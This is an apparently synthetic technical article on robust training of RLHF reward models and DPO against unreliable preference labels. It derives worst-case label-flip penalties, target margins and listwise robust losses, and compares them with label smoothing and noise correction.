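# Distributionally robust and worst-case regularisation of reward models

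## How reward models learn from preference labels, and what it means to trust a label too much

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, the reward, which estimates how good people would find the response. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the language model towards responses with high scores. The reward model learns from labels that say which of two responses is better, and many of these labels are unreliable. Ordinary training doesn't account for this, so with enough capacity and enough training steps, the reward model becomes nearly certain that the labelled response is better, even when the label records one person's hesitant choice.

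Distributionally robust and worst-case regularisation methods are remedies for trusting labels too much. They train a reward model to do well even after an imaginary adversary has changed the labels or the data within a fixed limit. In many cases, this problem simplifies to minimising the ordinary loss plus a penalty.

### From a label to a reward margin

Reward models are trained on preference pairs, each made up of a prompt, two responses and a label that names the better response. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives a typical example, in which a user asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift. One response discusses the factors to consider in 356 words, and the other says in 53 words that it depends on personal preference. Suppose an annotator picks the short response, and a half-trained reward model gives it a reward of 1.2 and the long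 one 0.4. The reward margin m, defined as the reward of the response labelled better minus that of the other, is then 0.8.

The Bradley–Terry model, introduced in 1952 for paired comparisons, converts the margin between two rewards, r₁ − r₂, into a probability. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) writes the probability that people prefer response 1 to response 2 as exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)), where r₁ and r₂ are the responses' rewards. This equals σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(m) = 1 / (1 + exp(−m)) is the logistic function. A margin of 0.8 gives a probability of 0.69. Adding the same constant to both rewards leaves the probability unchanged because it depends only on their difference.

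Training minimises the nominal loss, log(1 + exp(−m)), averaged over the data. This loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the observed label. For the necklace pair it is 0.371. Had the annotator picked the long answer, the loss at the same rewards would have been log(1 + exp(0.8)), or 1.171. The difference is 0.8, which is the margin m. Flipping a label always increases the loss by exactly m.

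The derivative of the loss with respect to the margin is −1 / (1 + exp(m)).

| Margin m | Probability of the label, σ(m) | Nominal loss | Slope of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.693 | −0.500 |
| 0.8 | 0.690 | 0.371 | −0.310 |
| 3 | 0.953 | 0.049 | −0.047 |
| 6 | 0.998 | 0.002 | −0.002 |

The slope is negative everywhere, so each training step on this pair raises the margin. The increases get smaller but never stop, so the nominal loss on a single yes-or-no label has no finite optimum.

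When several people label the same pair, let q be the share who prefer the first response (a soft label), and let m now mean the first reward minus the second. The average loss is q·log(1 + exp(−m)) + (1 − q)·log(1 + exp(m)). Its slope is σ(m) − q, which is zero at m = log(q / (1 − q)), so the best margin is finite if the annotators disagree. It is log 3, about 1.10, if three in four prefer the first response, and about 2.20 if nine in ten do. If all of them do, or if there was only one annotator, it is infinite.

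Over-trusting a label means fitting a larger reward margin than the label's reliability justifies. A label that is right three times in four justifies a margin of 1.10, which corresponds to odds of 3 to 1. A margin of 6 corresponds to odds of about 400 to 1. In a real network, all pairs share the same parameters, so fitting one pair can limit the margin on another. But this restraint is weak when the network has billions of parameters and each pair has only one label.

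### The same loss inside DPO

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model, and it inherits the problem intact. Rafailov and colleagues start from the usual second stage of RLHF, which maximises the expected reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the language model π and a fixed reference model π_ref. The reference is normally the model as it stood before preference training, and β sets how strongly the objective holds π close to it. The policy that solves this problem has a known form: π(y|x) is proportional to π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x, y) / β). Solving for the reward gives

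r(x, y) = β·log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β·log Z(x),

where Z(x) is a normalising constant that depends only on the prompt. It is the same for both responses, so it cancels in the margin. What remains is β times the difference between two log-probability ratios, one for each response, and Rafailov and colleagues put that margin straight into the nominal loss. The language model thus contains an implicit reward model: a response has a high reward to the extent that training has made it more probable than it was under the reference.

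β determines how far the policy must move from the reference to reach a given reward margin. With β = 0.1, a margin of 0.8 requires the odds of the chosen response over the rejected one to grow about 3,000-fold relative to the reference. With β = 0.5, the same margin needs only a fivefold change. A larger β does not cap the margin, however. In *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, Fisch, Eisenstein and colleagues (2024) consider a dataset in which no response appears in more than one pair and a model with one free parameter per response. They prove that the margins are infinite at every global minimum of the DPO loss, for any β above zero. The choice of β can slow the approach to this solution but cannot change it. The rejected responses end with probability zero, but the chosen ones need only keep some probability, however small, so almost all of the probability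 may go to responses that nobody labelled.

The set-up is idealised, though Fisch and colleagues point out that practice comes close to it, with one or at most a few labels per pair and far more parameters than data. A better objection is that developers stop training long before reaching a global minimum. Im and Li (2025) analyse this regime in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* They find that with plentiful, well-separated data, the trained model still orders almost all new pairs correctly under random label flips, up to flip rates not far below one half. However, their error measure counts only the sign of the margin. A model can rank nearly every pair correctly and still have margins of the wrong size, which matters once an optimiser starts to maximise the reward.

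### Why labels deserve less than full trust

Labels go wrong in several ways, and the differences matter for what an adversary ought to imitate.

The simplest error is a random slip, where an annotator misreads a response or clicks the wrong button. Im and Li model it with a flip rate ε, the probability that a label names the wrong response, which is the same for every pair. Asking annotators the same question twice gives some idea of how large ε is. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged 75 pairs again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices, and picked the same side in 68.0% of cases. If each label were wrong independently with probability ε, the two sessions would agree with probability (1 − ε)² + ε², so 68% agreement corresponds to ε = 0.2. This estimate is rough because the sample is small, and it probably overstates slips somewhat because the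 answer scale included "about the same" and some people may have switched to that option.

A single flip rate is not enough, because in the same retest the rate varied with the strength of the first preference. Participants repeated 73.9% of their choices where they had first called a response "much better", and 58.6% where they had said "slightly better". The second group consists largely of near-ties. A label on a near-tie is hardly wrong, since the two responses are about equally good, but the nominal loss gives it the same weight as any other label. Im and Li use a separate model for this case, in which the probability of each label depends on the true difference in reward divided by an uncertainty parameter ω. Near-ties are common. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found a median tie rate of 11.4% across pairs of models on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the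 answers of two models, rising to 21.1% where the models were closely matched. Datasets that force a choice record such ties as preferences.

Random errors average out over many labels, but systematic bias doesn't because it pushes the same way each time. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) measured five features of responses: length, list-like structure, jargon, flattery of the user and vagueness. On average, these features correlated at +0.36 with the preferences of trained models and at −0.12 with those of people, so the models had learned to reward features that people, if anything, slightly disliked. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) draw on sixty years of survey research to argue that there is a more basic problem with the labels, which is that annotators often answer without holding any opinion or form one on the spot from whatever the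 question makes salient. They accept that choices between clearly better and clearly worse responses are mostly sound, but they worry about value-laden judgements. The inconsistency was systematic in the datasets they studied, where removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

Annotators can also disagree without anyone making a mistake. Zhang and colleagues studied two datasets with several annotators per pair and found diverging preferences in 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. When they examined such pairs by hand, over 75% of the disagreements were influenced by taste in length, format or complexity, or by prompts open to more than one reading. The necklace question is one of these cases. For such a pair, q reflects a real split in preferences rather than a corrupted version of one correct label, so the right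 margin is the log-odds of q.

Standard reward models do not learn how divided annotators are. Zhang and colleagues tested Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, a strong public reward model at the time, on MultiPref pairs that most annotators had called a tie. It still gave the response it scored higher an average win probability of 0.76, compared with 0.84 on pairs where the annotators agreed on a winner. On pairs where annotators disagreed, the models they tested were about as decisive as on pairs where annotators agreed. Training a smaller model on every annotator's label instead of the majority vote lowered its confidence on ties from 0.66 to 0.58, but also lowered it from 0.79 to 0.67 on pairs where annotators agreed. These results show over-trust in labels directly, and are perhaps the best single piece of evidence that the problem occurs in trained models and not only in analysis of the loss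 function.

Labels also depend on whom the developer hires. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) compared the two pools of annotators in MultiPref, crowdworkers and screened experts. On the 2,885 items where each pool was unanimous, the pools chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time. Unanimous items are the easy ones, so this is a lower bound on how often the pools disagree. Over the whole dataset, the two experts on an item gave different labels 50.1% of the time, ties included. Both pools still ranked the six models in the same order, because errors on single items largely cancel in an average. Jha conjectures that they don't cancel for a reward model, which trains on the items one by one, but the study did not train one.

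Many developers now get their labels from AI judges, which are language models prompted to compare two responses. When Jha showed three judges each pair in both orders, the judges reversed their verdicts on 44.6%, 24.5% and 23.7% of items. Stronger judges do better. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) defines position bias as the distance of the first response's win rate from one half, and reports 0.192 for the small model Qwen 3 8B but 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Swapping the order reveals only some of a judge's errors. In *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), four judges matched a benchmark's reference answers on 47–51% of the pairs where the order changed their verdict, which is about what chance would give, and on only 60–69% of the pairs where it didn't.

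Estimates of the total error in a dataset vary so much that they are hard to use. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) reports noise rates of 1.44% for PKU-SafeRLHF, 3.58% for HelpSteer, 38.97% for HH-RLHF and 47.77% for SHP, all public preference datasets. Labels with a true flip rate of 47.77% would carry almost no information. The figures count samples flagged by an estimation method and probably mix slips, near-ties and honest disagreement. The paper also argues that error depends on the pair and is concentrated where prompts are complex or ambiguous, which is a safer claim than its percentages.

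### A game against an adversary

If nobody knows the error rate, and it differs from pair to pair, a developer can prepare for a range of possibilities instead of estimating one. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) does this by minimising the worst average loss over all data distributions near the observed one. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trace the idea to a 1958 study of how much stock to order when only the mean and variance of demand are known. In its general form the problem is

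min over θ, max over P in 𝒫, of E_P[ℓ(θ, Z)],

where θ stands for the model's parameters, Z for a training example, ℓ for the loss and 𝒫 for the ambiguity set, the set of distributions from which the adversary may choose. Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, describe it as a game between a leader and a follower. The learner commits to θ. The adversary then picks whichever distribution in the set gives that θ the highest loss, and the learner, who can foresee this, chooses the θ for which the damage is smallest.

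The usual ambiguity set contains every distribution within a distance ρ, the radius, of the observed data. At ρ = 0, the set contains only the observed distribution, and the problem reduces to the nominal loss. A very large radius is no better, because the data no longer affect the solution. Kuhn and colleagues cite a result that, as the radius grows without limit, the best robust investment portfolio splits the money equally among all assets, whatever their history. Choosing ρ between these extremes is hard in practice.

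Four ways of measuring the distance recur in the literature:

- Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one event.
- Kullback–Leibler divergence is the average, under the adversary's distribution, of the logarithm of the ratio between the new probability and the old.
- Chi-squared divergence is the average, under the observed distribution, of the squared relative change in probability.
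- Wasserstein distance is the least average distance over which one must move probability, like sand from one pile to another, to turn the first distribution into the second.

These distances have different scales, so the same radius allows different changes. If 75% of people prefer the first response in a pair and the adversary lowers that to 65%, the total variation is 0.10, the Kullback–Leibler divergence is 0.025 and the chi-squared divergence is 0.053. The Wasserstein distance is 0.10 if changing a label counts as a distance of one. With a radius of 0.05, the adversary can make this change under Kullback–Leibler but not under the other three. Kullback–Leibler and chi-squared divergence become infinite if the adversary gives probability to an example absent from the data, so under these two it can only make existing examples more or less common. Wasserstein distance allows new examples,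 but moving probability to them adds more to the distance the further they are from the old ones.

An ambiguity set must also specify which part of the training problem the adversary can change. Kim and colleagues let it change only the labels. They argue that developers control where prompts and responses come from, but that uncertainty about what people prefer remains however much data they collect. Earlier robust versions of DPO let the adversary change the whole joint distribution, and Kim and colleagues object that it could then put weight on prompts and responses that rarely occur, at the expense of the data the model actually encounters. Other methods let the adversary reweight examples without changing their contents, or replace a prompt or response with a slightly different one. Fisch and colleagues leave the data unchanged and let the adversary choose the reward function from a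 family of reward models that all fit the labels reasonably well.

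## Worst-case label flips and the penalty on the reward margin

The simplest adversary changes only the labels, not the prompts or responses. Suppose it can flip the label of each preference pair with probability at most ρ. Its best attack raises the expected loss on a pair by exactly ρ times the reward margin if the margin is positive, and by nothing otherwise. Training against this adversary therefore only requires adding this penalty to the loss. Three papers from 2026 arrive at the same penalty, or a close variant, by separate routes.

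### A single yes-or-no label

*TPO* (Jian and Yang, 2026) works out the case of a single label for DPO. The proof uses only the margin m and the logistic loss, so it also applies to a separate reward model.

The annotator has named the better response, so the observed label gives that response probability 1. The adversary may move probability ε to the other response, where ε is between 0 and the radius ρ. Jian and Yang measure the change by Wasserstein distance and count a flipped label as a distance of one, so the distance equals ε. Total variation gives the same number because there are only two possible labels. Kullback–Leibler and chi-squared divergence would be useless here because no finite radius would let the adversary introduce an unobserved label.

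The expected loss after the adversary's move is

(1 − ε)·log(1 + exp(−m)) + ε·log(1 + exp(m)).

Since 1 + exp(m) = exp(m)·(1 + exp(−m)), the second logarithm exceeds the first by exactly m. The expected loss is therefore

log(1 + exp(−m)) + ε·m.

This is a straight line in ε, so its highest point lies at one end of the allowed range. If m is positive, the adversary flips as much as it can and sets ε = ρ. If m is negative, the model already disagrees with the label, a flip would lower the loss, and the adversary does nothing. The worst-case loss is

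log(1 + exp(−m)) + ρ·max(m, 0).

For the necklace pair, with a margin of 0.8 and a radius of 0.1, the loss rises from 0.371 to 0.451. If the model had favoured the other answer by 0.8, the loss would have stayed at 1.171. The formula matches label smoothing with an error rate of ρ for positive margins but not for negative ones.

### The target margin

The penalty gives the loss on a single label a finite optimum. For positive margins the slope is now

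−1 / (1 + exp(m)) + ρ.

The first term shrinks towards zero as the margin m grows and the second stays constant, so they cancel at the target margin, m = log((1 − ρ) / ρ).

| Radius ρ | Target margin | Probability of the label at the target |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | infinite | 1 |
| 0.01 | 4.60 | 0.99 |
| 0.05 | 2.94 | 0.95 |
| 0.1 | 2.20 | 0.90 |
| 0.2 | 1.39 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 or more | 0 | 0.50 |

At the target, the model gives the label a probability of exactly 1 − ρ. The radius therefore limits how confident the model can become from a single label. For example, a radius of 0.25 gives a margin of 1.10, which is appropriate for a label that is correct 75% of the time.

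When ρ is 0.5 or more, the penalty at any positive margin outweighs the reduction in nominal loss, so the best margin is zero. It never becomes negative, even though an adversary with a radius of 0.9 could nearly reverse the label. At a negative margin, the adversary would stop flipping, and minimising the loss on the observed label would raise the margin again.

At ρ = 0.1 and m = 1, the nominal slope is −0.269 and the total slope is −0.169, so a training step still raises the margin, but at under two thirds of the usual rate. At m = 3, the nominal slope of −0.047 is too small to offset the penalty, so the total slope is +0.053 and the step lowers the margin. As the margin grows, the total slope approaches ρ but never exceeds it.

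At m = −1, the slope is −0.731 with or without the penalty. This is a limitation because, when a label is wrong and the model currently ranks the pair correctly, the penalty does not reduce the training signal towards the wrong answer. The penalty acts only once the model's ranking agrees with the label, and then it limits the size of the margin.

In DPO, where β scales the margin, even a finite target margin can require a large change from the reference model. A margin of 2.20 corresponds to preference odds of 9 to 1. To reach it with β = 0.1, the policy must increase the odds of the chosen response over the rejected one by a factor of 9¹⁰, about 3.5 billion, relative to the reference model. With β = 0.5, the factor is 81.

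The penalty also solves only part of the problem that Fisch and colleagues identified in DPO. In their idealised setting, the penalised loss reaches its minimum when every margin equals log((1 − ρ) / ρ), so a rejected response no longer has to end with probability zero. But the loss still depends only on the ratio between the two responses' probabilities, so both probabilities can fall together while responses that nobody labelled become more likely.

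### A separate budget for each pair

All three papers apply the radius to each pair or list separately. Suppose the radius is 0.1 and there are ten pairs, nine with a margin of 1 and one with a margin of 6. The adversary can flip each label with probability 0.1, which raises the average loss by 0.1 times the average margin, or 0.15. If the adversary could distribute the same total budget freely across pairs, it would flip only the most confident label, and the average loss would rise by 0.6. A shared budget would therefore penalise only the largest margins, whereas separate budgets penalise every positive margin at the same constant rate.

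Separate budgets also make the penalty easy to combine with other defences. In tri-level preference optimisation (TPO), the adversary can change labels, disturb the numerical representation of the prompt and reweight groups within the data, each within its own radius. Because these limits don't interact, the adversary can first choose the worst label for each fixed prompt and pair of responses. Jian and Yang replace the nominal loss with a closed formula for the loss under that choice, then solve the rest of the problem. The label radius can differ between groups, so a developer could trust one group's labels more than another's.

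### Soft labels and the tie zone

Li, Gaur and Aggarwal (2026), in *Oracle-Robust Online Alignment for Large Language Models*, start from a soft label q, with m again the first reward minus the second. The adversary may replace q with any p between q − ρ and q + ρ. The expected loss is

p·log(1 + exp(−m)) + (1 − p)·log(1 + exp(m)) = log(1 + exp(m)) − p·m,

which is again a straight line, now in p. If m is positive, the adversary lowers p by ρ and adds ρ·m to the loss. If m is negative, it raises p by ρ and adds ρ·|m|. Either way it moves the label against the model's current preference, and the penalty is ρ|m|.

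For positive margins, the slope of the penalised loss is σ(m) − q + ρ, which is zero where σ(m) = q − ρ. A positive margin requires σ(m) > 0.5, so this solution exists only if q > 0.5 + ρ. If q < 0.5 − ρ, the fitted probability is q + ρ. Between these two limits, the loss is smallest at a margin of zero, so the model fits the pair as an exact tie.

| Soft label q | Margin without the penalty | Fitted probability at ρ = 0.1 | Margin at ρ = 0.1 |
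|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 2.20 | 0.80 | 1.39 |
| 0.75 | 1.10 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.30 | −0.85 | 0.40 | −0.41 |

The tie zone arises because the absolute value has a sharp corner at zero. The same corner causes the lasso, a standard regression method, to set small coefficients to exactly zero. Outside the zone, the size of the probability shift is ρ for every pair, whether the annotators split 90 to 10 or 70 to 30. In a chi-squared version, however, it depends on q.

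Whether the tie zone helps depends on how many votes q is based on. If three out of five annotators preferred the first response, q is 0.6, but a 3–2 vote is hardly evidence of a preference, so treating it as a tie is sensible. If 600 out of 1,000 did, the preference is real and the correct margin is 0.41, which the penalty removes. The effect can be severe in small panels. With three annotators per pair, every split vote has a q of one third or two thirds, so a radius of 0.2 turns all of them into ties and only unanimous pairs keep a margin.

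### Why one penalty has one side and the other has two

The two formulas are special cases of one penalty. A yes-or-no label is a soft label with q = 1. Because probabilities must stay between 0 and 1, the adversary can lower q by at most q and raise it by at most 1 − q. The general penalty is therefore min(ρ, q)·m for positive margins and min(ρ, 1 − q)·|m| for negative ones. At q = 1, the second expression is zero, so only positive margins are penalised. With q = 0.95 and ρ = 0.1, the weight is 0.1 for positive margins and 0.05 for negative ones.

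Li and colleagues rule out these cases by assuming that q lies between δ and 1 − δ for every pair and that ρ is smaller than δ, so the adversary always has its full range in both directions. Under the Bradley–Terry model, δ = 0.1 means that no two responses can differ in true reward by more than 2.20. This excludes pairs on which almost everyone agrees, such as a correct and an incorrect answer to a sum.

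Even when q is well inside the range, a practical difference remains because most datasets contain single labels, not probabilities. Suppose the labels for a pair come in one at a time, with a share q naming the first response, and the developer applies the one-sided penalty to each. If the model prefers the first response, only the labels that agree with it incur the penalty. The average penalty is then ρ·q·m instead of ρ·m, and the fitted probability is q·(1 − ρ) instead of q − ρ. For q = 0.75 and ρ = 0.1, this gives 0.675 instead of 0.65, and the tie zone ends at q = 0.556 instead of 0.6. An adversary who sees each label before acting gains nothing from its budget on labels that already contradict the model, so at the same radius it does less damage than one who shifts the underlying probability.

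### When the policy chooses the pairs

Jian and Yang assume a fixed dataset, whereas Li and colleagues study online training, in which the current policy generates both responses to each prompt and a preference oracle compares them. The oracle is either a pool of annotators or a learned reward model. Its errors are more dangerous in this setting than with a fixed dataset, because a policy that learns to exploit an error also generates more responses that trigger it.

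The penalty on each pair is the same as before. Li and colleagues write its average as ρβ·E|h|, where h is the difference between the two log-probability ratios in DPO. The margin m equals βh, so this is the average of ρ|m|. The worst case is more pessimistic than assuming a mistaken reward model, because the adversary can choose a different shift for every pair, and the resulting preferences need not be consistent with any single reward function.

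What changes is the average, because it now runs over pairs that the policy itself generates. The policy can reduce the penalty by shrinking its margins, or by no longer producing pairs with large margins. This second route destroys convexity, the property that guarantees that any local minimum is a global one. Li and colleagues prove it with a small example. There is one prompt with two possible responses, and a single parameter θ sets the probability of the first response to σ(θ). The reference has θ = 0. When the two sampled responses differ, |h| equals |θ|; when they are the same, it is zero. The average is

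R(θ) = 2|θ|·σ(θ)·σ(−θ).

This is 0 at θ = 0, 0.393 at θ = 1 and 0.420 at θ = 2. It is not convex, because a convex function with the same values at θ = 0 and θ = 2 would be at most 0.210 at θ = 1.

The same formula can also give a small penalty when the policy has moved far from the reference. At θ = 6, R has fallen to 0.03 because the policy gives the first response 99.8% of the time, so nearly every sampled pair consists of two identical responses, whose margin is zero. A policy can thus avoid most of the penalty by collapsing onto one response. Doing so does little to reduce the nominal loss, since a pair of identical responses has a loss of log 2, the same as a tie. Still, a low average penalty in online training does not show that the policy has stayed close to the reference on the responses it has stopped producing.

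Li and colleagues tested the penalty on an artificial problem with 12 candidate responses per prompt. They gave the oracle a bias towards certain stylistic features, which shifted its preferences by up to 0.075 when style and true reward disagreed. They trained one policy without the penalty and one with ρ = 0.075, the value that performed best in validation. The penalised policy had the lower worst-case loss on all ten random seeds, averaging 0.6932 against 0.6960 for the unpenalised policy. Its loss under the true preferences was slightly higher, at 0.6931 against 0.6923.

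These results support the formula more than the method. The formula predicts a gap of 0.075 × 0.1 × 0.4928 = 0.0037 between the unpenalised policy's worst-case and true losses, where 0.1 is β and 0.4928 is the measured average of |h|. This matches the observed gap. But 0.6931 is also log 2, the loss of a policy that is identical to the reference and treats every pair as a tie. The penalty cut the average |h| to 0.0025, so the robust policy had learned almost nothing, and the reference policy would have had almost the same worst-case loss without any training. The unpenalised policy had not learned much either, since its average margin of about 0.05 corresponds to a preference of 51 to 49. If the true preferences were that close, nearly all of them fell inside the tie zone.

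### Ranked lists

Some datasets rank several responses to the same prompt. The Plackett–Luce model extends Bradley–Terry to this case by treating a ranking as a series of choices, first of the best response in the whole list, then of the best among those that remain, and so on. At each stage, a response's chance of being picked is proportional to the exponential of its reward. The loss is the negative log-probability of the observed ranking, and with two responses it reduces to the ordinary preference loss.

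Wu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization*, let the adversary move a probability of up to ρ from the observed ranking to any others. It does the most damage by moving all of it to the single ranking with the highest loss. The robust loss is therefore

(1 − ρ) × (loss of the observed ranking) + ρ × (loss of the worst ranking).

Wu and colleagues prove that sorting the responses from lowest reward to highest gives the worst ranking. This avoids searching through every possible order, of which there are 24 for a list of four and over 3.6 million for a list of ten.

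The proof takes two adjacent responses in a ranking, with the higher-reward one first, and swaps them. The swap changes the set of available responses only at the stage where the second of the pair is chosen. That set now contains the higher-reward response instead of the lower one, so the sum of exponentials at that stage is larger and the loss rises. Repeating such swaps increases the loss each time until the rewards run from lowest to highest.

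If three responses have rewards 2, 1 and 0 and the observed ranking follows that order, the loss is 0.721, while the reversed ranking has a loss of 3.721. At ρ = 0.1, the adversary adds a tenth of the difference, or 0.3. With only two responses, the adversary's ranking puts the lower-reward response first. This flips the observed label when the margin is positive and matches it when the margin is negative, so the extra loss is again ρ·max(m, 0).

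Reward gaps in lists also have finite targets, but the targets differ from gap to gap. For three responses at ρ = 0.1, setting the derivatives of the robust loss to zero gives a gap of 1.59 between the first and second rewards and 2.29 between the second and third. Splitting the list into its three pairs and penalising each at the same radius would make both gaps 1.63. The list version therefore allows much more confidence that the last response is the worst.

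The worst-case error under this adversary is implausible. Wu and colleagues motivate the method partly by near-ties and inconsistent annotators, which would mostly swap neighbouring responses. The worst case instead reverses the model's whole order, because total variation treats all wrong rankings as equally far from the observed one. A distance that counted swaps would place a complete reversal farther away than a single swap. With long lists, the penalty may therefore guard against errors that hardly ever happen, and even a small radius can have a large effect.

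Wu and colleagues also cover online training, where the policy generates the list. Their adversary still starts from the observed ranking, while Li and colleagues' adversary starts from the oracle's probability. With two responses per prompt, the methods therefore give different objectives at the same radius, for the same reason as with single labels above.

### What depends on log-linear policies

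All three papers prove some of their theorems only for log-linear policies. In such a policy, the probability of a response y to a prompt x is proportional to exp(θ·ψ(x, y)), where ψ is a fixed list of features and θ holds the weights to be learned. The margin is then linear in θ, which makes the mathematics tractable. In a large language model, the features also change during training, and the margin is a far more complicated function of the parameters.

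| Result | Requires log-linear policies |
|---|---|
| One-sided penalty and target margin (Jian and Yang) | No |
| Two-sided penalty ρ\|m\| (Li and colleagues) | No |
| Robust loss for lists, with the worst ranking found by sorting (Wu and colleagues) | No |
| Convergence of the learned parameters as data grow (Jian and Yang) | Yes |
| Weak convexity and convergence in online training (Li and colleagues; Wu and colleagues) | Yes |
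| Convexity and convergence on a fixed dataset of lists (Wu and colleagues) | Yes |

The formulas for the penalty hold for any model because the adversary acts after the model has set its margins, so the derivation doesn't depend on how the model produced them. Only theorems about training need the assumption. On a fixed dataset, Wu and colleagues show that the robust loss is convex in θ and that a standard training method comes within any chosen distance of its global minimum. In the online setting, both they and Li and colleagues obtain only weak convexity, meaning that adding a large enough quadratic term would make the loss convex. Their methods then approach a point where the loss is nearly flat, which may not be the global minimum.

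The guarantees are loose even for log-linear policies. Jian and Yang bound the distance between the parameters learned from a sample and those that unlimited data would give. Ignoring logarithmic factors, their bound is inversely proportional to the fourth root of the smallest group's size, so halving the bound takes about sixteen times as much data. In Wu and colleagues' online analysis, the bound on the number of training steps grows with the sixth power of the number of responses in a list, so going from two responses to four multiplies it by at least 64.

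## How the penalty differs from label smoothing and noise correction

Label smoothing and noise correction also address unreliable labels and, like the worst-case penalty, change the loss by a multiple of the reward margin. Smoothing trains the model as if each label were wrong with a small fixed probability. Correction adjusts the loss so that its average over random label flips at a known rate equals the loss on clean labels. Smoothing and the worst-case penalty leave the model less confident than ordinary training would, while correction leaves it more confident. Papers sometimes call smoothing "correction" or the reverse, so writing all three losses in the same notation helps distinguish them.

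### Three multiples of the margin

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) describe label smoothing and noise correction for DPO in *Provably Robust DPO*. They credit the smoothed version, conservative DPO (cDPO), to a 2023 note by Eric Mitchell and call their own correction robust DPO (rDPO). The same formulas work for a separate reward model. Both methods combine the nominal loss on the label with the nominal loss on the opposite label. The loss on the opposite label is larger by exactly m.

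Smoothing takes a weighted average of the two:

(1 − ε)·log(1 + exp(−m)) + ε·log(1 + exp(m)) = log(1 + exp(−m)) + εm.

Correction subtracts the second loss instead of adding it, then rescales:

[(1 − ε)·log(1 + exp(−m)) − ε·log(1 + exp(m))] / (1 − 2ε) = log(1 + exp(−m)) − εm / (1 − 2ε).

The worst-case penalty adds ρ·max(m, 0), so it matches smoothing only at positive margins.

Let c = ε / (1 − 2ε), and let m be the margin in favour of the truly better response. The corrected loss is the nominal loss minus cm if the label is correct, and the nominal loss plus m + cm if it is flipped. These cases have probabilities 1 − ε and ε, so the extra terms average to εm − c(1 − 2ε)m, which is zero, and the corrected loss equals the nominal loss on average.

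The slopes show how hard one label pulls on the margin when ε and ρ are both 0.1.

| Margin m | Nominal | Worst-case penalty | Smoothing | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −0.731 | −0.731 | −0.631 | −0.856 |
| 1 | −0.269 | −0.169 | −0.169 | −0.394 |
| 3 | −0.047 | +0.053 | +0.053 | −0.172 |
| 6 | −0.002 | +0.098 | +0.098 | −0.127 |

Smoothing and the penalty differ only in the top row, where the model ranks the pair against the label. If that label is wrong, smoothing weakens its pull, unlike the penalty. Correction strengthens the pull by 0.125 at every margin, whether the label is right or wrong. Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge that on a flipped label rDPO moves the model in the wrong direction faster than DPO or cDPO, and they rely on correct labels outnumbering flipped ones.

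### One pair with many labels

Suppose many annotators label the same pair, 80% of them prefer response A, and each label enters training as a separate yes-or-no judgement. Let m be A's reward minus B's, and keep ε and ρ at 0.1.

| Loss | Fitted probability that A is better | Calculation | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 0.80 | the observed share | 1.39 |
| Worst-case penalty | 0.72 | 0.8 × 0.9 | 0.94 |
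| Smoothing | 0.74 | 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 | 1.05 |
| Correction | 0.875 | (0.8 − 0.1) / 0.8 | 1.95 |

If 87.5% of clean labels favoured A and one label in ten flipped at random, the observed share would be 0.875 × 0.9 + 0.125 × 0.1, or 80%. Noise correction works back from the observed 80% to the clean 87.5%. Label smoothing applies the original calculation to the observed share, which amounts to adding noise again to labels that are already noisy. The adversary behind the penalty flips only the labels for A, which agree with the model.

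The best answer depends on why 80% of the labels favour A. If the labels contain no errors, it is 0.80. If one label in ten was flipped at random, it is 0.875. If 70% of people prefer A, but another 10% of the labels favour it only because A is longer and labellers like length, the best answer is 0.70. In that case the penalty comes closest and noise correction is furthest away, further than making no adjustment.

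All four fitted probabilities are above one half, so all four losses rank A first. More generally, for a pair with many labels and ε below one half, neither smoothing nor correction changes which response wins, and the penalty can only turn a narrow win into a tie. Differences in ranking accuracy between these methods must therefore come from limited data, parameters shared by many pairs, and the course of training.

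### What each loss assumes

Noise correction makes the strongest assumption, that every label flips independently at the same known rate. This is realistic when the developer adds the noise. *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (Zhou, Wu and Orabona, 2025) studies one such case, randomised response, a privacy technique that flips people's answers at a chosen rate so that no single answer reveals what the person thinks. Otherwise the developer has to guess the rate, and Chowdhury and colleagues suggest tuning ε by cross-validation.

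If noise correction assumes too high a flip rate ε, the reward model becomes overconfident in the labelled preferences. Suppose the true flip rate is 0.05 and 90% of clean labels favour response A. Then 86% of observed labels favour A, and correcting with ε = 0.1 gives a probability of 0.95. If 99% of clean labels favour A, the corrected probability is 1.05, which no finite margin can match. Setting the penalty's ρ too high has the opposite effect and makes the model underconfident.

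The penalty assumes only that each label's flip probability is at most ρ, whatever that probability depends on, so the loss is pessimistic when flips are random. Smoothing and correction both use a single flip rate, but smoothing uses it to limit the model's confidence in the labelled response, while correction uses it to estimate the share of labels that would favour each response if none were flipped. If a pair has only one label, one label in ten is wrong, and either response was equally likely to be better beforehand, then the labelled response is better with probability 0.9. Under both smoothing and the penalty, the model's confidence stops rising at exactly 0.9. A single label gives correction very little information about the share it estimates.

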